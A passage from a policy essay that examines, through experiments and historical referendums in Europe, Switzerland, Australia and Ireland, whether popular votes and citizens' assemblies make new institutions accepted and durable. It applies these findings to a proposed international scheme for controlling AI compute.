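The larger set of experiments points the other way. In one of them, 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station read that either local citizens or expert officials had decided on the ban. On a scale from 0 to 1, a referendum raised acceptance by 0.10 and getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.40. Someone who lost a referendum would therefore be about 0.30 less willing to accept the decision than someone who got their way from the experts. Across all the experiments, Esaiasson and colleagues estimated that the outcome had about twice the effect of the procedure. They then asked a random sample of 1,001 Swedes about a ban on begging, which was controversial at the time. Having citizens decide instead of councillors raised acceptance by only 0.02, which could easily be due to chance, while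 the outcome changed it by 0.42.

Participants thought direct votes were fairer, but in 25 of the 27 main experiments they also thought a procedure was fairer when it gave them the result they wanted. A fair process may therefore win over fewer opponents than a government hopes, because opponents judge the process partly by its result.

Werner and Marien (2020) argue in *Process vs. Outcome?* that researchers often judge participatory processes against an ideal in which losers are as content as winners, when the fair comparison is the way representatives decide now. The Swedish results give this some support. At the station, holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to experts raised the perceived fairness of the process by 0.29, more than a favourable outcome did. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow that fair procedures may build trust in the authorities over many years, which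 an experiment lasting one lesson cannot detect. In an Italian experiment by Vittori and colleagues (2024), some procedures left people who disliked a policy as satisfied as certain groups who had got their way.

*Do Direct-Democratic Procedures Lead To Higher Acceptance Than Political Representation?* (Towfigh, Goerg and colleagues, 2016) found that Germans accepted decisions made by direct vote more readily when they cared about the topic. In March 2011, days before a state election and shortly after the Fukushima accident, 613 residents of Rhineland-Palatinate judged decisions on nuclear energy, school graduation and religious education. Each participant read that one of the two big parties, the parliamentary majority, an expert committee or the voters themselves had made the decisions.

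Overall, the direct vote made no clear difference to acceptance. It raised acceptance by about 7%, or 0.2 points on a five-point scale, on topics that a respondent considered very important, and lowered it by 5% to 6% on topics that seemed unimportant. The gain came from people who opposed the decision or only leaned towards it, the group whose consent a government would be seeking. But one extra step of agreement with the decision, on a four-step scale, went with an increase in acceptance almost four times as large as the gain from a direct vote on a very important topic.

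A referendum would therefore do more to help a compute control scheme last than it would for a patent court, because more people care strongly about AI than about patents. Changing the scheme so that fewer people disliked it would still help much more than a referendum would.

### Margins, turnout and repeated defeats

These experiments treated every referendum result as equally decisive, but Sveinung Arnesen and three colleagues (2019) asked Norwegians to judge imaginary referendums on European Union membership in which turnout, margin and winning side varied at random. Depending on these conditions, the share of people who thought the government should follow the result ranged from a quarter to almost everyone. People on the losing side wanted a larger majority than winners did before they would treat the vote as a mandate.

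Later surveys found much the same elsewhere. *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*, which covers 17,956 people in six European countries, also found that people need more convincing to accept a change they opposed than to accept no change. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Ballot*, found a similar bias towards the status quo in seven countries. This bias would count against a new AI body at first, because its opponents would be losing to a change. But once the body had operated for ten years, it would be the status quo, and the people trying to abolish it would need the convincing majority.

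Losing several votes in a row seems to do further damage. Kern, Marien and Muradova, in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* (2024), asked 2,146 people in Ireland to vote in three mock referendums and told them after each whether the majority had agreed with them. The researchers made up these results and assigned them at random, so winners and losers did not differ systematically beforehand. After the first vote, losers' willingness to accept the decision was 1.79 points lower than winners' on a seven-point scale, a very large gap. Each extra loss also lowered people's rating of how fair the process was.

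One or two defeats did not affect trust in politicians and parliament. Three defeats lowered trust by 0.7 points on a 40-point scale and satisfaction with democracy by about a quarter of a point out of ten. These effects are small, though they came from only a few minutes of imagined defeats. They still suggest a drawback to splitting an AI proposal into three questions, because the same minority could lose all three on one day.

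### Eleven votes on lasting transfers of power

Participants in these experiments answered within minutes and did not have to live with the result, whereas voters in Wales, Britain, Denmark and Ireland lived with the results of their referendums for decades.

| Vote | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wales: create an assembly | 18 September 1997 | 50.3% yes |
| Wales: wider lawmaking powers | 3 March 2011 | 63.5% yes |
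| Britain: stay in the European Community | 5 June 1975 | 67.2% yes |
| Britain: stay in or leave the European Union | 23 June 2016 | 51.9% leave |
| Denmark: Maastricht treaty | 2 June 1992 | 50.7% no |
| Denmark: Maastricht treaty with opt-outs | 18 May 1993 | 56.7% yes |
| Denmark: drop the defence opt-out | 1 June 2022 | 66.9% yes |
| Ireland: Nice treaty | 7 June 2001 | 53.9% no |
| Ireland: Nice treaty, second vote | 19 October 2002 | 62.9% yes |
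| Ireland: Lisbon treaty | 12 June 2008 | 53.4% no |
| Ireland: Lisbon treaty, second vote | 2 October 2009 | 67.1% yes |

Opposition to the Welsh assembly faded after the 1997 referendum. Surveys found that roughly four in ten people in Wales opposed having any elected assembly in 1997, and roughly two in ten by 2003. Going by the Norwegian findings, the assembly should have had a hard time. Its majority was 6,721 votes on a turnout of about 50%, so only a quarter of the electorate had voted for it, and in 1979 Welsh voters had rejected an earlier plan by four to one.

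The assembly's design probably helped it last by giving its opponents seats to protect. The Conservatives had campaigned against it and had just lost all their Welsh seats in the House of Commons. Because the assembly used a partly proportional voting system, they won nine of its 60 seats in 1999, and Nick Bourne, who had campaigned for a no vote, led their group there for more than a decade. A party formed to abolish the assembly has never won a seat in it.

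The vote also changed what politicians thought they could do. A 2017 British law states that the Welsh institutions are permanent and that only a referendum in Wales may abolish them. Parliament could in theory repeal that promise, but breaking it would be politically damaging. The Greater London Council, which Parliament had created by ordinary law without a referendum, had no such protection. Margaret Thatcher's government disliked its Labour leadership and abolished it in 1986.

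Britain's 1975 vote produced a far larger majority than the Welsh one, but it settled less. In 1980 the Labour Party's conference voted to leave the European Community, and the party's 1983 manifesto promised withdrawal without a second referendum. Labour lost that election heavily and later changed its mind, while hostility to Europe grew among Conservatives. Meanwhile, a series of treaties gave European institutions more power, and British governments ratified them all without asking voters. Opponents could fairly say that the public had approved a common market but had never been asked about a union.

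The Lisbon treaty made this complaint much stronger. Britain's main parties had promised a referendum on the EU constitution, but French and Dutch voters rejected it first. Governments then moved most of its contents into the Lisbon treaty, which the UK Parliament ratified in 2008 without a referendum. David Cameron, then opposition leader, had promised a referendum on Lisbon but dropped the promise in November 2009, once every member state had ratified the treaty. In 2016, as prime minister, he held a referendum on EU membership, and voters chose to leave.

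After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, hundreds of thousands of people marched for another referendum, and Parliament repeatedly rejected the terms of departure before the country left in January 2020. By 2024, most people told pollsters that leaving had been a mistake. Yet Labour, which had campaigned to remain, won that year's election on a promise not to rejoin. The referendum had not changed the minds of many who voted to remain, but it still restrained the politicians who agreed with them.

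### Asking again

In June 1992, Danish voters rejected the Maastricht treaty, which created the European Union, by fewer than 50,000 votes. The other members did not want to renegotiate it, and that December they agreed to let Denmark stay out of the single currency, common defence, parts of justice policy and EU citizenship. Danes approved this version the following May. On the night of the vote, rioters fought police in Copenhagen, and officers fired more than 100 shots and wounded at least 11 people. Opponents of the treaty founded the June Movement, named after the first vote, and it held seats in the European Parliament until 2009.

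Like the treaty, the concessions lasted. Danes voted to keep the currency exemption in 2000 and the justice exemption in 2015. They gave up the defence exemption only after 29 years, when Russia had invaded Ukraine. An exemption granted to win a second vote may last a generation, because only another vote can remove it. If a country joined a compute control scheme on condition that its military data centres were exempt, the other members should expect that exemption to last a very long time.

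Denmark also shows that a regional minority may not accept a national majority's decision. When Danes voted to join the European Community in 1972, about 70% of voters in Greenland, then part of Denmark, voted no, but Greenland had to join with the rest of the country. After gaining home rule, Greenland narrowly voted to leave in a 1982 referendum and left in 1985. People who lose a vote can resist the result much more effectively when they live in the same place and have their own government.

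Critics often cite Ireland as proof that governments repeat a referendum until voters give the right answer, but the vote counts from its two referendums on the Nice treaty complicate that claim. The number of no votes barely changed, from about 529,000 to 535,000, while yes votes doubled from about 453,000 to 906,000. Turnout had been only 35% the first time. Before the second vote, the government added a guarantee that Ireland would not join a European common defence without another referendum, but the result seems to have changed mainly because more supporters voted.

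In Ireland's second referendum on the Lisbon Treaty, the no vote fell by about 268,000, so some opponents must have changed their minds or stayed at home. Between the two votes, other governments had promised that Ireland would keep its own European commissioner and that the treaty would not affect its taxes, neutrality or abortion law. The financial crisis had also made isolation look frightening. Libertas, the main group campaigning against the treaty, had run for the European Parliament a few months before the second vote and won no seats in Ireland. The anger at being asked twice did not produce a lasting movement to leave the Union.

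Ireland has held a referendum on every major European treaty since it joined, while Britain held none on any of them. This does not show that regular votes kept Ireland in, because Ireland also gained much more from membership, in farm payments and foreign investment, and its large parties all supported it.

### Treaties, executive agreements and the door marked exit

The United States has never held a national referendum, so researchers there can only study whether a harder route through Congress makes a commitment last. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared treaties approved by two thirds of the Senate with agreements that rested on ordinary legislation. He used the State Department's yearly lists of agreements in force from 1982 to 2012 to measure how long each one lasted. Many were still in force in 2012, so he used survival analysis, a statistical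 method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

Nyarko found that US treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after he allowed for differences such as subject matter. He takes this as evidence that the two forms are not interchangeable. A president who makes the effort to win 67 senators may be showing other governments that the promise is serious. Presidents may also choose the treaty form for promises they already expect to keep, in which case treaties could last longer even if the Senate's vote does nothing to make them last.

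Most agreements on such lists are routine arrangements between two countries, which few presidents have reason to attack. International organisations are more exposed. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and bodies, including the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Later that month the country completed its withdrawals from the World Health Organization, which it had joined under a 1948 act of Congress, and from the Paris climate agreement, which Barack Obama had joined on his own authority. One president abandoned commitments made through all three American routes. The International Atomic Energy Agency was not on the January list, which suggests that presidents spare bodies whose work they still want.

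Changes in a state's relations with other members seem to explain withdrawals from international organisations better than how the state approved its membership. *Hello, Goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) studied 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals. States were more likely to leave when their preferences moved away from those of other members, when they lost power inside the organisation, or when other states had left. Nationalism was not the main driver of withdrawals.

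This is worrying for a compute control scheme, because a government whose companies had fallen behind might have all three reasons to leave at once. Its rivals would be refusing to approve its training runs, its views on acceptable risk would have changed, and another member might already have left. A popular vote for the scheme ten years earlier would make leaving more embarrassing but would not remove any of those reasons.

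### Why survival rates mislead

Comparing how many institutions survive with and without a founding vote would be a misleading test of whether the vote makes them last, because the institutions put to a referendum are not chosen at random.

Suppose 100 new institutions are popular and 100 are contested, and that 90% of the popular ones and 50% of the contested ones survive 30 years. Suppose also that 80 of the 200 hold a popular vote, and that the vote has no effect on survival. Whether the institutions that held a vote survive more often than the others then depends entirely on which 80 held one.

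| Which institutions get a vote | Survival with a vote | Survival without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Governments choose: 60 popular, 20 contested | 80% | 63% |
| Opponents force votes: 20 popular, 60 contested | 60% | 77% |

A referendum appears to raise an institution's chance of lasting by 17 percentage points in the first row and to lower it by 17 in the second, although it has no effect in either.

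Governments prefer votes that they expect to win. *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums* (Elections Etc, 2016) counts 186 victories for change in the 268 national referendums (69%) held since 1990 in democracies outside Switzerland, although some of those victories failed because turnout was too low. Pressure for referendums also comes from people who are unhappy with their representatives' decisions. Eck and Paulis (2025), in *Defending the Status Quo or Seeking Change?*, argue that supporters of losing parties have more reason to want referendums than supporters of the government do. In a survey experiment, Foelsch and colleagues (2024) found that people's support for holding a vote depends mainly on what they expect to gain from it.

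Another distortion is that an institution that loses its referendum is usually never created, so it isn't counted among the failures. The Welsh assembly is the list's best example of durable acceptance, but it would not be on the list if 3,361 voters had switched sides in 1997.

A better test compares countries that approved the same institution by different routes. The Lisbon treaty allows this comparison, because Ireland put it to voters while the other 26 EU members ratified it through their parliaments. Britain, one of those 26, has since left the EU, and many people there resented having had no say. Ireland and the other 25 are still members. The Unified Patent Court will eventually allow the same comparison, because Denmark joined by referendum and the other members did not, but the court opened only in 2023.

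## What voters decided when central banks and constitutional bodies were on the ballot

A central bank is a much closer precedent for the seven keyholders than a patent court. Central bankers are a few experts whom voters cannot remove, and they keep adjusting one technical setting, an interest rate, that affects everybody. The keyholders would be in the same position, adjusting a compute threshold. Congress created the American central bank by ordinary law, but voters in several other countries have accepted or rejected one, and there is fairly good evidence of what they thought they were deciding.

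### How Switzerland got its national bank

In the 1880s, some twenty to thirty Swiss banks printed their own notes. This arrangement had already failed once, in 1870, when war broke out between France and Prussia. The banks stopped lending, and cash became so scarce that some employers could not pay wages, according to *The Swiss Banking Law* (Landmann, 1910), a study published by an American commission that was considering a central bank for the United States.

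On 18 October 1891, 59.3% of Swiss voters approved a constitutional article giving the federal government the sole right to issue banknotes. The article left open whether a state bank or a private company under federal supervision would issue them. The government later explained, in a message to parliament reproduced by the referendum database Swissvotes, that politicians had agreed in 1891 that the old system was untenable. But they disagreed so much about the new bank that a more definite article might have failed in parliament. The vagueness also helped with voters. Bolliger (2010), in *Banknotenausgabe*, describes supporters on the left who wanted a state bank whose profits would pay for social reform, and business leaders who wanted orderly payments and no state bank.

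In 1894 the cabinet split three to three, and the president cast the deciding vote for a state bank. Parliament passed the law in 1896, and opponents collected 79,123 signatures against it, well over the 30,000 they needed. On 28 February 1897, 255,984 men voted against the bank and 195,764 (43.3%) voted for it, on a turnout of 64.6%.

Bolliger (2010), in *Das Nein zur Bundesbank als Abrechnung mit Radikalen und Sozialisten* ("The No to the Federal Bank as a Settling of Scores with Radicals and Socialists"), reports that nobody disputed the bank's monetary task, in parliament or in the campaign. Opponents called a state bank the first step towards abolishing private property. In French-speaking Switzerland they attacked it as more federal bureaucracy. Supporters appealed to dislike of high finance, sometimes with an antisemitic undertone.

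Landmann sorted the no voters into four groups. He estimated that about 150,000 of them voted no in every referendum. The others were French-speaking opponents of federal power, people worried about the finances of their canton (a Swiss state), and business people who wanted a private bank. If his estimate is right, about 106,000 no voters were open to persuasion, and the law would have passed if 30,111 of them, or 28%, had changed sides. The government's next successful design dealt with the persuadable groups one at a time.

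| | State bank, rejected in 1897 | National bank, law of 1905 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | The state, with two fifths of the capital from the cantons | Cantons two fifths, existing note-issuing banks one fifth, private shareholders two fifths |
| Who covers the bank's debts if it cannot | The federal government | Not the federal government |
| Bank council | 25 members, ten chosen by the cantons | 40 members, 25 named by the government and 15 by shareholders |
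| Profits | All to the cantons | A limited dividend to shareholders, the rest to the federal government and cantons |
| Compensation for cantons | A share of the profits | Fixed yearly payments as well as a share of the profits |
| Main offices | Bern | Bern and Zurich |

The bank's job stayed the same, but there were changes to who owned it, who appointed its council and who bore the losses. The government calculated that the cantons would lose about 1.76 million francs a year by giving up their own notes, and it offered them nearly 280,000 francs more than that. Business got seats on the council but not a majority. Private shareholders could not dominate either, because the law required officials to favour small investors. The Swiss National Bank's *Erster Geschäftsbericht* (1909), its first annual report, lists 12,256 private shareholders, only one of whom held more than 400 of the 100,000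 shares.

The Swiss National Bank's *Chronicle of monetary events* records that a bill failed in parliament in 1901 because of a dispute over where to put the headquarters. After the 1905 law passed, nobody forced a referendum, and the bank opened in June 1907. So Swiss voters approved the principle and rejected one design, but never voted on the design the country adopted. The possibility of another defeat probably shaped that design more than any vote in favour could have.

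This suggests that opponents of a compute control scheme might attack its appointments, headquarters and distribution of money rather than its threshold. Complaints about these are easier to resolve than a fundamental objection to limits on AI.

### Two attempts to give the bank orders

Swiss citizens can propose constitutional amendments by petition, and they have used this power to try to change the Swiss National Bank's policy a century after its founding. A 2014 initiative from members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party would have required the bank to keep at least 20% of its assets in gold, store all its gold in Switzerland and never sell any.

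The ban on selling would have meant that the central bank's gold holdings could grow but never shrink. For example, a bank with assets of 100 billion francs, including 20 billion in gold, might double its assets to 200 billion in a crisis and have to raise its gold to 40 billion. When its assets fell back to 100 billion after the crisis, it would still have 40 billion in gold, so it could no longer sell 40% of what it owned. A ballot measure that let the keyholders lower the compute threshold but never raise it would create a similar problem.

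A month before the vote, 44% of people in one poll supported the initiative. The bank then campaigned harder and warned that the rule would encourage speculators to attack the limit it had set on the franc's rise against the euro. On 30 November, 77.3% voted no on a turnout of 49.8%. *Goldener Käfig für die Nationalbank bleibt chancenlos* (Strasser, 2019) summarises a survey taken after the vote. People who voted no mainly feared that the initiative would restrict the bank's ability to act, while those who voted yes mainly feared for the safety of gold stored abroad. Both concerns related to the bank, though more than a third of respondents could not describe the proposal correctly.

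Less than seven weeks later, in January 2015, the bank abandoned its limit on the franc without warning, although it had just asked voters to protect that policy. The vote had left the bank free to do this.

In 2018 another initiative, on sovereign money, would have given the national bank more power. When a commercial bank lends someone 10,000 francs, it credits the borrower's account with newly created money. The initiative would have ended this and let only the national bank create money. The national bank opposed the initiative, and opponents warned that politicians would press the bank to pay for popular causes. On 10 June, 75.7% voted no on a turnout of 34.6%.

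Milic, Reiss and Kübler (2018), in *Zusammenfassung der VOTO-Studie zur eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 10. Juni 2018*, surveyed 1,509 eligible voters and found that 58% had trouble understanding what the proposal was about. Among no voters, 21% said they followed the recommendation of someone they trusted, compared with 8% of yes voters. Another 17% of yes voters were expressing distrust of commercial banks. Opponents placed about 90% of the newspaper advertisements, according to Burger (2019), in *Das Schweizer Geldsystem bleibt, wie es ist*, so the advice that reached people was rather one-sided.

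Swiss voters have refused both to restrict the central bank and to expand its powers. The 2014 survey gives some evidence that they trusted the experts, but almost all the large parties also opposed both initiatives, and many people vote against any change they do not understand.

### Votes on the euro

The Maastricht treaty created the euro and the European Central Bank (ECB). The day after Danish voters narrowly rejected it in June 1992, President François Mitterrand announced a referendum in France, although parliament could have ratified the treaty. Denmark later won an exemption from the euro, and in 2000 its government asked voters to give up the exemption. Sweden held a referendum on adopting the euro in 2003.

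| Country and date | Decision | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 20 September 1992 | Ratify the Maastricht treaty | 51.0% yes | 69.7% |
| Denmark, 28 September 2000 | Join the euro | 53.2% no | 87.6% |
| Sweden, 14 September 2003 | Join the euro | 55.9% no, 42.0% yes, 2.1% blank | 82.6% |

Mitterrand was unpopular, and the French vote became a standard example of second-order voting, in which people vote on the government rather than the proposal. A referendum held between elections makes this especially tempting because people can punish a government without putting the opposition into office. The effect can be large enough to defeat a popular proposal. Suppose that 60% of voters favour a compute control scheme but only 35% approve of the government behind it, and that the two opinions are unrelated. If 40% of people vote on the government and the rest on the scheme, the yes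 vote is exactly 50% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35%), and the scheme loses if any more people vote on the government.

The political scientist Mark Franklin and his colleagues argued in the 1990s that support for the treaty in the Maastricht referendums had followed the popularity of each government. Danish researchers disagreed, and thought that Danes had mostly voted on Europe itself. French voters approved the treaty only six months before the governing Socialists lost most of their seats in parliament. Leading figures on the right, including Jacques Chirac, had backed it, which made it easier for people who disliked President Mitterrand to vote yes.

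In a televised debate that September, Mitterrand told viewers that Europe's political leaders would decide monetary policy and the central bank would only apply it. In fact, the treaty gave monetary policy to the ECB and forbade it to take instructions from governments. Some of the 51.0% of French voters who approved the treaty therefore probably thought they were voting for a bank under political control. A leader campaigning for the seven keyholders would be tempted to make a similar claim, because "our government keeps the last word" is easier to campaign on than a rule requiring five signatures out of seven.

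Voters in Denmark and Sweden rejected the euro even though their governments, the main employers' groups and most large newspapers supported it. Jupille and Leblang (*Voting for Change*, 2007) used exit polls from both countries to separate people who disliked the euro from people who disliked the EU altogether. They then compared two motives, calculation (the expected economic effect) and community (attachment to a nation or to Europe). Community mattered strongly in both countries, while the effect of calculation was clearest in Sweden.

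The difference makes sense because Sweden let its currency float, so joining the euro would have meant giving up its own interest rate. Denmark already tied the krone closely to the euro, and its central bank had to follow the ECB's decisions whether or not Denmark joined. Joining would have changed Danish interest rates little and given Denmark a seat on the ECB's governing council, but Danes chose to keep their own notes and coins. A country that refused to join a compute control scheme but bought its chips from members could likewise end up following the rules without holding a key.

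Sara Hobolt and Patrick Leblond argue in *Is My Crown Better than Your Euro?* (2009) that people treat a strong currency as a sign of a strong country, so both economics and identity make them less willing to give up their own when the euro looks weak. By September 2000 the euro had lost about a quarter of its value against the dollar since its launch in January 1999, and the ECB and other central banks stepped in to support it six days before Danes voted. A currency's price in a given week is weak evidence of whether a central bank is well designed. Voters may judge AI keyholders by similarly weak evidence, such as whether a frightening incident has happened that month.

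### Bulgaria joins without a vote

Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026 without a referendum. President Rumen Radev had proposed one in May 2025, but the speaker of parliament, Nataliya Kiselova, refused to put his proposal to a vote, saying it conflicted with the constitution and the European treaties. The Constitutional Court had ruled against a similar referendum the year before. Bulgaria had promised when it joined the EU to adopt the euro, so on this view the question was already settled.

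Sweden had made the same promise when it joined in 1995. Its government still held a referendum and accepted the result, and the country has stayed out ever since by not meeting one of the entry conditions. So a country has more political choice about whether to hold a vote on a duty it has already accepted than Kiselova's argument implies.

Polls in 2025 showed Bulgarians split over adopting the euro, often with opponents slightly ahead. Bulgaria's experience could eventually show whether people come to accept a central bank they had no direct say in joining. Eleven months is too short to judge, particularly as many people blame a new currency for any price rise in its first year.

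### Australia's Voice

The Indigenous Voice would have been a body of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people with the right to advise parliament and the government. Its supporters wanted it in the constitution because parliament had set up its predecessor, an elected Indigenous commission, under ordinary law in 1990 and abolished it in 2005.

On 14 October 2023, 60.1% of Australians who cast a formal vote rejected the Voice. Turnout was about 90% because voting is compulsory. A change to the constitution needs a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states, and the Voice lost in all six. Polls had put support at around 60% the year before, but it fell steadily, especially after the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, came out against the proposal in April 2023.

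Few people who voted no in Australia's referendum on an Indigenous body seem to have objected to Indigenous people having a say in matters that affect them. Nicholas Biddle and colleagues at the Australian National University surveyed more than 4,000 people just after the vote. Nearly nine in ten supported the principle, including about three quarters of those who had voted no. The most common reason for voting no was fear that the body would divide the country. The result is hard to explain as a protest against the government, because Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's party won a landslide in May 2025.

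The Australian amendment left the Voice's membership, functions and procedures for parliament to decide later. The Swiss article of 1891 was just as open, which helped it because the main political groups each hoped to win the later argument and so campaigned for the article. One of Australia's two main parties opposed the Voice, and that party's supporters used the missing details as a reason to vote no. A compute control scheme could leave its details open only if most of the major parties supported it from the start.

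Losing the referendum also did more harm than not holding one would have. Albanese had said he would not create the Voice by ordinary law if voters rejected it, and he did not. South Australia had passed a law for its own state Voice in March 2023 without a referendum. It held the body's first elections five months after the national defeat, although about 64% of the state's voters had rejected the national version.

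### Italy's councils chosen by lot

In Italy, judges and prosecutors belong to one profession, and a single council manages their appointments, promotions and discipline. I-CONnect's *Democratic Triumph or Missed Opportunity* explains that each group therefore takes part in decisions about the other's careers. Giorgia Meloni's government wanted to separate the two careers, give each its own council and move discipline to a new court. A lottery would have picked most council members, two thirds of them from among the judges or prosecutors themselves and one third from a list of lawyers and law professors that parliament had voted on. The lottery was meant to break the organised factions that dominate council elections.

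Italian voters rejected the justice reform on 22 and 23 March 2026. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice* (2026) puts the no vote at 53.75%, while Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, No victory with 54%* (2026) gives 53.25%, with a turnout of 58.9%. Verfassungsblog's *No, Grazie* (2026) gives a no vote of 53.2% and a turnout of 55.7%. The lower figures probably include Italians abroad, who favoured the reform but are less likely to vote.

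Rainsford (2026) reported in *Italian voters reject proposed judicial reforms in referendum* that the referendum had turned into a vote on the government. Opposition leader Elly Schlein encouraged that reading by saying the result showed an alternative majority. There was a precedent in 2016, when Matteo Renzi lost a constitutional referendum and resigned as he had promised, but Meloni had made no such promise.

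The voting pattern does not show whether people were voting on how Italy organises its judges or on Meloni's government. La Sicilia's *Referendum, the voting map* (2026) reports that one in three supporters of the League, a party in her coalition, stayed at home. They may have been unhappy with the government, or they may not have cared how judges are organised. Left and right also disagree about judges for reasons unrelated to Meloni, so a vote along party lines can still be a vote on the judicial question. The newspaper contrasts the high turnout with the 30.6% who took part in Italy's 2025 referendums, but the 2026 vote had no quorum, while the 2025 referendums needed 50% turnout, which gave opponents a reason to stay away.

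The result doesn't show whether Italians disliked the lottery, because a single question covered the whole reform, which changed seven articles of the constitution.

### Voting without knowing the details

Many voters in these cases were badly informed, but that may matter less than it seems. In November 1988 Californians voted on five complicated, competing proposals on car insurance, which insurers, lawyers and consumer groups had spent tens of millions of dollars promoting and attacking. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters about what they knew and how they had voted for *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994). People who knew little about the proposals but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like people who knew the details, while people who knew neither voted differently.

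The industry's opinion worked as a cue because everyone could see that insurers wanted higher profits, while most drivers wanted lower premiums. A driver could look at what the insurers supported and vote the other way. But Lupia judged voters' choices by comparing them with those of well-informed voters, who can also be wrong. They may know what a proposal contains but not what effects it will have, and with a new kind of institution even experts may not know the effects.

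An AI referendum would offer voters plenty of cues, but the most prominent would be hard to interpret. The biggest AI companies might support a compute control scheme because they believe the danger is real, or because licences would keep out smaller competitors. If a voter considers both equally likely and expects the big companies to support the scheme in either case, their endorsement gives the voter no information. A small developer's endorsement would be much more informative. If the voter thinks a small developer has a 50% chance of backing a useful scheme and a 5% chance of backing one that only protects its largest rivals, its support should raise the voter's confidence that the scheme is useful from 50% to 91%.

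By the same reasoning, the four big labs' September 2026 call for a slower pace is a weaker cue than it appears. The chief executive of a smaller company gives voters a more useful cue when he supports the rules than when he complains about who writes them. Support from companies that sell chips would also be informative, since limits on training runs could reduce their sales. Foreign endorsements are ambiguous. Some American voters would take Chinese support as proof that both sides had accepted the same limits, and others as proof that China had got the better deal.

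Party recommendations would probably matter most, as they did in Australia, but they also make it hard to distinguish sensible use of cues from second-order voting. Someone who trusts a party's values and follows its advice on compute thresholds is using a reasonable shortcut, while someone who votes no to embarrass the president is not judging the scheme. Because both might cast the same ballot, researchers can tell them apart only by asking voters what they knew and why they voted as they did, preferably within a few days of the vote.

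Cues help voters least in judging the keyholders' power to change their own rules. A trade union or a scientific academy can tell voters whether it likes the scheme as written, but it has no special knowledge of where the threshold will be in ten years. Governments could still make cues easier to use. California's official voter guide prints arguments for and against each measure, along with their signers' names. A guide to an AI referendum could also list the companies that would need permission to train their models and say whether each one supported the scheme.

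## Whether an assembly's verdict persuades the wider public

A citizens' assembly could give voters another cue. Most people will never study emergency powers over AI chips, but they might follow the advice of a hundred ordinary people who have. Lafont argues that the public has no good reason to defer in this way. Ireland offers the most evidence on whether people do so anyway, because since 2015 its voters have decided on six proposals that began in an assembly.

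### Two Irish votes on one day

When a coalition took office in Ireland in 2011, Labour wanted same-sex marriage but Fine Gael, the larger party, was lukewarm, so they passed the matter to a new Constitutional Convention. *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2015) describes the Convention as a body of 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and an independent chair, with eight topics to consider. Over a weekend in April 2013 the members heard speakers including a bishop, adults who had grown up with same-sex parents, and a gay opponent of the change, and 79% of the members then voted for same-sex marriage.

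Prime Minister Enda Kenny had avoided giving an opinion, but he soon endorsed the recommendation. On 22 May 2015, 62.1% of voters approved same-sex marriage. Turnout was 60.5%, the highest for an Irish referendum in 20 years.

On the same day as the marriage referendum, the government asked voters to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21. The Convention had supported a lower age, though only by 50% to 47%, and 73.1% of voters said no. Support for the Convention's two proposals differed by 35 percentage points among the same electorate, so the Convention's approval cannot have persuaded many voters by itself. Campaigners for same-sex marriage had knocked on doors all over the country, while hardly anyone campaigned for younger presidents. Elkink and colleagues found that the canvassing worked by getting people to vote and did little to change how they voted.

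### Abortion: a verdict that matched the polls

Ireland had banned almost all abortions in its constitution since 1983. In 2016 a minority government, which needed the vote of an independent member of parliament who wanted reform, referred the subject to a new Citizens' Assembly. It had 99 citizens, a chair and no politicians. After five weekends of meetings, the members voted in April 2017 to let parliament legislate for abortion, and 64% wanted it available without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy.

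A parliamentary committee then studied the report and recommended abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The government published an outline of the law it would pass if the referendum succeeded. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted yes.

Most of the public already agreed with the assembly before it reached its verdict, so the referendum result doesn't show that the assembly persuaded them. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020), in *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*, commissioned a poll of 1,029 adults while the assembly was still meeting, and 62% favoured removing the ban. Thirteen polls before the referendum averaged 65%, almost exactly the final result.

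The members were also more liberal than the country. At the third weekend, when organisers first allowed the researchers to ask, 9% of members wanted to keep the ban, compared with 23% in the poll. Recruiters had told people they would discuss abortion, and Farrell and colleagues suspect that some conservatives stayed away. Most of the change in opinion during the assembly came from members who had been undecided, especially those without a degree.

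In the exit poll that RTÉ, the national broadcaster, ran with four universities, only 1% of voters said they made up their minds after the Citizens' Assembly. Another 75% said they had always known how they would vote, and 12% said they decided during the campaign. People are poor judges of what influenced them, so the assembly's true effect may be larger. But it would have to be much larger to have decided the result, because the yes side won by about 33 points.

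The same poll found that only 52% of voters supported abortion on request up to 12 weeks, the most contested part of the plan. Voters accepted it as part of a package. Similarly, a public might approve a compute control scheme for its limits on training runs while barely accepting its keyholders.

### What knowing about the assembly changed

According to *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022), about two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the Citizens' Assembly, and around half could correctly describe its main features. This level of awareness is high for a body of this kind, and it took months of news coverage of a subject the country had argued about for 35 years.

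Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *The death of conservative Ireland?*, used the exit poll to test whether voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. Interviewers spoke to 3,779 voters and asked roughly a third of them whether three statements about the assembly were true. After the researchers adjusted for age, religion, party and opinion on abortion, each correct answer was associated with about 40% higher odds of a yes vote. By this estimate, someone with a 50% chance of voting yes with no correct answers would have a 74% chance with three. The effect was about half as large when the researchers counted missing answers as wrong.

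One of the three statements, the false claim that the assembly had included only citizens who favoured repeal, complicates this finding. A no voter who thought the assembly was rigged might well have called this claim true, and would then have counted as less informed. Supporters of repeal also had more reason to read about an assembly that agreed with them.

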